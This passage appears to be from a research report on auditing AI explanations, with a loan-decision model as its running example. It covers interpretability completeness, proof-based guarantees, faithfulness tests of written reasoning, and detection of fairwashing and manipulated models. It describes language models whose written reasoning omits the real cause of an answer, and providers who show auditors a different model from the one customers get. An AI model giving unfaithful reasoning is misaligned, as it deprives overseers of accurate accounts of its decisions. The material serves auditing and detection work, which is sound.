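| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same scores to compare ways of choosing which features are active in a substitute for Qwen3-8B-Base, a much larger open model. JumpReLU, the method Anthropic used, activates a feature when its strength passes a learned threshold. Per-Layer TopK activates the 10 strongest features in each of 36 layers, and Cross-Layer TopK activates the 360 strongest across all layers. The scores are averages over 100 prompts.

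| Method | Active features per token | MLP variation unexplained | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Even the best substitute left more than a quarter of the variation in the MLPs' outputs unexplained, so a completeness score of 0.90 doesn't mean that the features capture 90% of what the MLPs do. JumpReLU reproduced the MLPs least accurately but had the second-highest scores, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. They used only prompts on which the model predicted the right token, so the scores don't show how well the graphs explain the model's mistakes.

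*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) adapts the graphs to long conversations by describing the average activity over each turn. This makes the graphs much smaller, but averaging discards details specific to individual tokens.

### What an unexplained remainder can hide

The part of a model's computation that an explanation leaves out can decide the answer, even when that part is small. Suppose the bank's language model approves a loan when the inputs to its final decision add up to more than zero. One feature contributes +5, another contributes -4.5, and an error node contributes -1. The total is -0.5, so the model refuses the loan. Without the error node, the total would be +0.5 and the model would approve it. Ignoring signs, the error node contributes 1 out of a total input of 10.5, so the completeness score for the final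 decision is about 0.90. The auditor can conclude that the graph doesn't fully explain the refusal, but not that the missing cause was gender or that anyone was hiding it.

Sometimes the errors cover the part of the graph that researchers most want to understand. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, a garbled request to write malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The substitute was trained on more ordinary text, so it probably reproduced the model poorly on such an unusual prompt.

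Even a graph without error nodes can leave out the reason for an answer. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose the year in which the Second World War ended, its graph connected the answer "B" to features at the right option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as right. The completeness score doesn't reflect this gap because it measures only error nodes. The graphs also show only active features, so they can leave out a feature whose suppression determined the answer.

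The corrected replacement model may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. An auditor who wants to rely on a particular path in a graph should therefore change something on that path in the original model and check the result.

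An explanation can also have a perfect score without being useful. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that a graph built from all the original MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. The graph leaves nothing out because it keeps every original neuron, but a person may still be unable to read it.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure what an explanation leaves out by using it to try to prove a minimum for the model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input always gives the exact accuracy, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible.

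Any part of the model that the explanation leaves out can lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee, because the proof has to assume the worst case for that part. Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 5 over its closest rival. If the unexplained parts can reduce the lead by at most 2, the model is certainly right. If they might reduce it by 6, the proof has to count the input as a mistake, even if the model actually gets it right.

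Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 tiny models with one attention head and no MLPs. Each model receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must return the largest. The models do this by giving much more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to show that it is enough to check simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The model must be right on a given sequence if it is right on all the simpler ones that use only that sequence's numbers and have the same largest and last numbers. Their shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, and assume the worst case for whatever else affects it.

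| Proof | Calculations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9%, but the explanation and the proof together guarantee only 70.2%. A better way of combining the worst cases had already raised this guarantee from 34.9% without any change to the models. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that the explanation described more accurately.

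The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. If a layer can stretch a difference by a factor of up to k, the possible error after it is

new error = k × error from the previous layer + error added by this layer

If each layer can double the error it receives (k = 2) and add an error of 1, the possible error grows from 1 after the first layer to 1,023 after the tenth. The real errors may largely cancel, but the proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they cancel. In one calculation, Gross and colleagues got a possible error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the resulting guarantee worthless.

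*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended this approach to MLPs in models that do modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as on a clock. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to avoid writing each proof by hand. It applied a crosscoder, which describes activity in many layers with one shared set of features, to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers but none for the full model, and according to the paper, the method isn't yet practical for large models.

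*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves narrower claims about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, that hold for all sufficiently small changes to one input. An auditor could use this to check that a finding about one applicant doesn't depend on minor details of the input, but the proof wouldn't cover other applicants.

### Omissions in written reasoning

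Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. This reasoning is the easiest of these explanations to read, but it doesn't divide the output into contributions whose total can be checked. Recoverability, the property that the output can be computed from the explanation and the input, doesn't establish completeness either. If the reasoning ends with the answer, anyone can recover the output by reading the last line, whatever the text leaves out.

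In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that language models often reach conclusions through biased shortcuts while giving reasoning that looks logical. He tested whether the reasoning affects the answer. A system based on GPT-4o answered a question step by step. Khanzadeh then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, let the system write the remaining steps again, and had another model judge how similar the two answers were. If the answer hardly changed, he counted the reasoning as unfaithful.

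| Type of question | Answers that hardly changed |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics | 20% |

*Project Ariadne* reports an overall figure of 76.7%, but it is unclear how many cases this is based on. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, yet gives the figure for 30 pieces of reasoning. The percentages in the table can't come from those 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 cases and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35. If the overall figure is based on 30 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 88%.

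The test also doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Because the system wrote the later steps again, it could correct the false step, and Khanzadeh reports that it often did. The corrected steps may then have produced the answer. A system may also be able to reach the same answer either through the written steps or from memory. Blocking the written steps has little effect if the system can still answer from memory, just as removing the name mover heads had little effect on GPT-2 small. The lower rate for mathematics fits this explanation, since a system is less likely to have memorised the result of a calculation.

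Tests like this check whether the model uses the steps it wrote, so a model can pass while leaving out the most important step. Suppose the bank's language model uses both income and gender but writes only about income. If the auditor reverses the sentence about income and the decision changes, the reasoning passes even though it omits gender.

To measure omissions, an auditor needs to know of something that influenced the answer, and adding a hint can provide this. Suppose the auditor asks 200 multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a note that an expert chose a particular wrong option. The model switches to that option on 60 questions and mentions the note in its explanation for 24 of them, which leaves 36 apparent omissions. If asking again without the note produces 10 such switches, some of the 36 may be due to chance, but about 26 or more are probably real omissions.

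The bank's auditor can do the same with an application by changing only the applicant's sex. If the decision changes and the reasoning discusses only income, the reasoning omits a cause of the decision. A model that reliably mentions an expert's note may still omit the applicant's sex, so the auditor has to test each factor that matters.

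## What an auditor can detect with each kind of access

An auditor can detect a manipulation only if it changes something the auditor can observe. The discriminating clip model and the honest model have the same gradients for every real applicant, so an auditor cannot tell them apart by analyzing those gradients, but can by comparing their decisions, which differ.

Often honest and dishonest banks differ only in how likely they are to produce a given explanation. Suppose dishonest banks produce suspicious-looking explanations 50% of the time and honest banks 30% of the time, and the auditor sees nothing else. Accusing every bank with such an explanation catches half of the dishonest banks and wrongly accuses 30% of the honest ones. To do better, the auditor needs other evidence, because more sophisticated statistics on the same explanations won't help.

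| The auditor has | Can expose | Can miss | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | Reasons that contradict each other | A consistent false story | Some honest model could have produced the same explanations |
| Queries of the auditor's choosing | Unequal treatment of men and women, strange outputs on off-data inputs | A separate model for customers, mistreatment of a few unusual people | The auditor sees only the answers to its own queries, from whichever model the bank connects |
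| Model weights | Invented explanations, discrimination that the gradient misses | A different model in daily use, a fault nobody thought to look for | The weights determine every output but don't show which outputs to check |
| Training data and code | Weights that someone edited after training | A model picked from thousands of ordinary training runs | Rerunning the code reproduces the picked model |
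| A cryptographic commitment to the model, with proofs | A swapped model, a report that doesn't follow from the agreed method | A committed model built to get innocent explanations | The proofs cover the calculation, not what the method overlooks |

### Explanations and past decisions

An auditor who has only the explanations can look for contradictions, such as a supposedly linear model for which more income helps one applicant and hurts another. An auditor who also has the applicants' records and the decisions can estimate what honest explanations would look like. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) tried this in *Deceptive AI Explanations* with two text classifiers, one for film reviews and one for abstracts of scientific papers. They used GradCAM to measure each word's relevance to the answer, then falsified the results by either setting the relevance of certain words to 0 or multiplying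 every word's relevance by a random factor between 1 − k and 1 + k.

The auditor in this test can't run the provider's model. It trains 35 networks to imitate the model's decisions, varying their size and the share of the data they learn from. It then computes explanations for all 35 and averages them. If a word has relevance r in one explanation and m on average, its deviation is (r − m)². The auditor averages the deviations over all words and texts, and becomes suspicious if the provider's average deviation is far outside the range of the 35 networks.

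Suppose an honest explanation gives a word a relevance of 1 and the 35 networks give it 0.8 on average. Its deviation is 0.04. Multiplying the relevance by a random factor raises the expected deviation to 0.04 + k²/3, which is about 0.05 for k = 0.2 and 0.25 for k = 0.8. Setting the relevance to 0 raises the deviation to 0.64.

The results fit this calculation. On the film reviews, the test detected even small omissions. It also reliably detected random factors with k = 0.8, but missed some with lower k. Squaring also makes one important omission easier to detect than several minor ones. If the networks agree with the honest explanation, omitting a word with a relevance of 2 adds 4 to the total deviation, while omitting two words with a relevance of 1 each adds 2. A bank whose model infers gender from twenty minor features would therefore be harder to catch than one that leaves gender out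 of its explanation.

The test works best when the auditor can guess roughly what kind of network the provider uses. Schneider and colleagues found that detection became harder when the 35 networks were more varied, because their honest explanations then differed more. An honest provider with an unusual model might also fail the test.

Schneider and colleagues prove that some lies are undetectable without knowledge of the subject. If a provider calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and explains each answer accordingly, its reports match those of an honest model trained on data with the labels swapped. When they trained a detector on labelled examples of honest and deceptive reports, it was more than 90% accurate for strong alterations. For very slight alterations, its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

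People were easy to fool in an experiment by Schneider and colleagues. The researchers showed 200 people classifications of film reviews, each with an explanation supporting it, and asked whether the classifications were correct. Some of the classifications were the reverse of the model's decision. The researchers excluded people who answered carelessly, which left 140. Their average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.74 for the genuine classifications and 3.58 for the reversed ones.

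*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* presents **AXE**, a newer test that also uses only records, decisions and explanations. Under AXE, an explanation is good if the features it ranks highest predict the model's output. For each applicant, AXE finds the other applicants who are most similar in the explanation's top features, then predicts that the applicant received the same decision as most of them. The score is the share of correct predictions.

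Suppose a bank lends to every man and no woman, and both groups have the same range of incomes. If the bank explains its decisions by gender, the most similar applicants all have the same gender and got the same decision, so the score is 100%. If it explains them by income, about half of the similar applicants are of the other gender and got the opposite decision, so the score is about 50%.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* tested AXE on ten switching models of the kind that Slack and colleagues built. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature as important. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the false one in all ten cases. Explanations naming race or gender scored at least 0.955, while those naming the features that the switching models were built to display scored at most 0.765. Of two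 older measures, which alter the features and record how much the output changes, one failed in three cases and the other in seven. Both query the model on off-data inputs, where a switching model applies its harmless rule. AXE uses only real records, so the switch does not affect it.

These were easy cases, because each model used only one feature on real records. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the decisions, not whether the model uses it. If tax were always 0.4 times income, an explanation naming income and one naming tax would get the same score, whichever the model used. A feature unrelated to the decisions can also score about 90% if the bank refuses 90% of applicants. The auditor should therefore compare the score of the bank's explanation with the score of one that names gender.

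### The auditor's own queries

An auditor who can query a model can change the sex in a record and run the model again. This exposes most of the discriminatory models in this report, whatever their explanations look like. The auditor can also enter impossible tax payments, or run CAD-Detect to look for a switching model. But these queries test only the model that answers the auditor, so a bank could connect the auditor to a fair model and keep using the discriminatory one for its customers.

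In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor can't detect from queries alone that a provider is answering them with a substitute model, if the substitute passes the fairness test. They propose checking the answers against a second source that the provider doesn't control, such as the decisions customers see on the public website. If the auditor could match every record across the two sources, a single mismatch would prove that the provider gave the auditor different answers from the ones customers saw.

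Matching is seldom perfect. The website might show an applicant's first name but not the gender, so the auditor has to guess it. Let p be the share of comparisons that agree when the provider is honest, and let q = 1 − p. If the provider alters a share γ of its answers, the probability of a mismatch rises from q to

γ × p + (1 − γ) × q

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matched correctly, and the second covers unaltered answers that it matched wrongly. With 127 comparisons and p = 94.2%, an honest provider produces about 7 mismatches on average and more than 12 in under 5% of audits, so the auditor can treat more than 12 as evidence of manipulation. A provider that alters 32% of the compared answers produces about 43 mismatches on average.

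Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated such an audit on US census records, with a model that predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men. The provider altered just enough answers to raise that ratio above 80%, the passing threshold. The table shows how often 127 comparisons, out of a budget of 750 queries, exposed four ways of altering the answers.

| Manipulation | Setting needed to pass | Detected |
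|---|---|---|
| Turn a share of women's negative answers positive | 32% | 70% |
| Raise women's scores | 54% | 57% |
| Turn only the women's negative answers closest to the threshold | 30% | 37% |
| Turn each of women's negative answers at random | 36% | 80% |

When 32% of answers are altered, the formula predicts almost certain detection, not a 70% detection rate. This may be because the 32% refers only to women's negative answers, so the share of all answers altered was much smaller. The 10-point difference in detection rates between the first and last manipulations is also a reason for caution about the exact rates, since the paper describes nearly the same procedure for both. The low detection rate for targeted changes matters most, because a provider who knew about the audit would choose the method that was hardest to detect. With about 340 comparisons, detection of the first manipulation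 reached 100%, but making more comparisons leaves the auditor fewer queries for measuring fairness.

The auditor also has to estimate p, the share of honest comparisons that produce a mismatch, without the provider's help. Otherwise, a bank could make 43 mismatches look normal by persuading the auditor that p is 34%. The second source has to show what customers really get, so the bank must not recognise the auditor's test customers and treat them differently.

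This test compares only decisions, so the explanations the auditor received can be false even if there are no mismatches. If there are too many mismatches, the explanations may describe a model that has never been used on customers.

### Model weights and unknown faults

An auditor with the weights can compute the explanations itself and immediately detect invented ones. It can also compare several explanation methods, check the completeness gap and project gradients onto the data manifold. But it still has to know what to look for, even when nobody is hiding anything.

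Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a signal unrelated to the task. The classifiers estimated age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees, or recognised dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared in the training images of only one class. A classifier counted as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For the normal classifiers used for comparison, the figure was below 10%.

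Researchers who knew about the tag could examine images that contained it, and the attributions usually highlighted it there. On the hand X-rays, the attributions' similarity to an ideal explanation showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. On images without the tag, the explanations of the faulty and normal classifiers differed, sometimes considerably, but a person couldn't have inferred from them that a tag was responsible. No attribution method reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

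The attributions also raised false alarms. When the tag was in the image, they tended to highlight it even for classifiers that ignored it. On the hand X-rays, the attributions' similarity to the explanation showing only the tag was still 0.46 to 0.61.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad attributions, TCAV scores for concepts such as "stripes", the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

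| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people who didn't know about the signals somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The only group that clearly rejected the model knew about the signals and had TCAV, which tests concepts that the user names in advance.

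The bank's auditor is in a better position than these participants because it is legally required to check gender. It would be much less likely to discover that the model penalises applications scanned at one branch. Explanations help an auditor confirm a suspicion more than form one, and confirming it requires records that contain the suspected feature.

### Training data and code

The weights don't show how the bank arrived at them. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of steering a model's decisions without making it noticeably less accurate. Hard manipulation means editing the weights after training, while soft manipulation means training many reasonable models and keeping the one that gives the desired result.

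In a model made of decision trees, an edit can change one person's score and nobody else's. Each applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, and the score is the sum of the numbers stored in those leaves. Suppose the first tree has leaves 1 and 2, and the second has leaves 3 and 4. Anna is in leaves 1 and 3, Ben in 1 and 4, and Carla in 2 and 3. Adding 1 to leaf 1 and subtracting 1 from leaf 4 raises Anna's score by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. A fourth applicant in leaves 2 and 4 would lose a point, so this kind of edit requires a model with enough leaves to separate everyone whose score must stay the same. Chou and colleagues prove a general version that also covers neural networks with a large enough last layer.

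In tests on four datasets, editing the model could reverse the decision for every person in the validation data except one. Each time, the model's average squared error stayed within 1% of the original. The edited model answers every query consistently, so an auditor who can only query it can't tell that someone edited it. An auditor with the training data and code can, because running the code on the data produces the unedited model.

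That doesn't work for soft manipulation. Chou and colleagues trained between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, varying the model type, settings and data preparation. They then counted the people who got the opposite decision from at least one model whose error was within 1% of the reference model's. The last column adds four requirements, including one on equal treatment of groups.

| Dataset | Decisions they could reverse | With the extra requirements |
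|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| US census incomes | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German Credit | 48.5% | 35.0% |

If the bank hands over the code and data for the model it kept, the auditor can rerun them and get exactly that model, but the result won't show that the bank discarded 2,000 others. Chou and colleagues conclude that only pre-registration exposes this. The bank would have to declare beforehand which models it will train and how it will choose among them, so that the auditor can check whether the chosen model follows from the plan. Chou and colleagues support this conclusion with an argument, not an experiment, and they assume that providers describe their work vaguely but don't forge documents. A bank could also run its search in secret and register the plan afterwards, so it should have to register the plan before it has the data.

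*Adversarial Multiplicity* is about decisions, but a bank could search for convenient explanations in the same way. Among thousands of equally accurate models, it might find one for which SHAP ranks gender low. If that model really does use gender less, its explanation is correct and the search may have done some good. An auditor could investigate this by changing the gender in real records, but not by studying the training code.

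Pre-registration suits a single analysis, such as expert evidence for a court, better than a product that changes every month. For products, Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that a customer can contest a decision using the version that made it.

### Proofs about a secret model

Banks often refuse to show their models to anyone, but an auditor can use cryptography to check some claims about a model without seeing it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but the bank can't later pass off different weights as the ones it committed to. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone verify that a calculation on secret data was correct without seeing the data.

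When a customer applies, the bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof. The proof covers each step of the explanation:

1. The altered copies of the application are genuinely random. The bank commits to a secret random number in advance, the customer sends another, and the sum of the two determines the copies. Neither side can choose them.
2. The weight of each copy follows from its distance to the application.
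3. The committed model really gives the stated output on every copy.
4. The linear model fits those outputs almost as well as possible.

Searching for the best linear model inside the proof would be slow, so the bank finds a model beforehand and proves only that it is close to the best. Suppose the model's error, including LIME's penalty for using many features, is 10.2, and the bank can prove that no linear model has an error below 10.1. The bank's model is then at most 0.1 worse than the best one, and the customer doesn't need to know how the bank found it.

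Yadav and colleagues tested this on neural networks with two layers of 16 units and on forests of five or six trees, using 300 altered copies per explanation. For the networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce on a large server and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. A variant that first looks for the nearest point with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. Those networks have fewer than 1,000 weights, so these figures are weak evidence of how much time and storage large models would need. The times and proof sizes might be acceptable for a bank that makes a few hundred loan decisions a day.

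The proof prevents the bank from inventing a reason, rerunning LIME until it likes the result, or explaining a different model from the one that made the decision. But the bank can still commit to a switching model, and LIME will then describe the harmless rule. The proof will be valid because every step is correct, even though the explanation is misleading.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. That might not be enough, since a provider can tailor the training data, as Chou and colleagues point out. An auditor also couldn't tell from such a proof how many other models the bank had trained and rejected.

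The commitment may be more useful to an auditor than the proven explanation. If the bank has to prove that every answer comes from the committed model, including its answers to the auditor, it can't use a fair model for audits and another for customers. If the auditor then changes the sex in a record and the decision changes, the auditor knows that the model used for customers would do the same.

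### What the law grants

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision with serious adverse effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, unless other EU law already grants such a right. The article doesn't prescribe an explanation method or require the explanation to be complete. American lenders must similarly give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. Such a list can be true and still account for only part of a score.

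Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*National Law Review*, July 2026), it moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. A refused borrower therefore can't safely rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

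Some auditors can demand more than explanations. Article 74 of the Act gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, full access to the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. The article gives no such powers to a customer, a journalist or a private auditor. Schneider and colleagues want the law to guarantee auditors access to the model itself, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want it to guarantee access to the interface the public uses.

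Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis. Every field required some documentation, and in most, a regulator or court could request the training data or code. No field required pre-registration, so a bank could pick its model from thousands and still comply.
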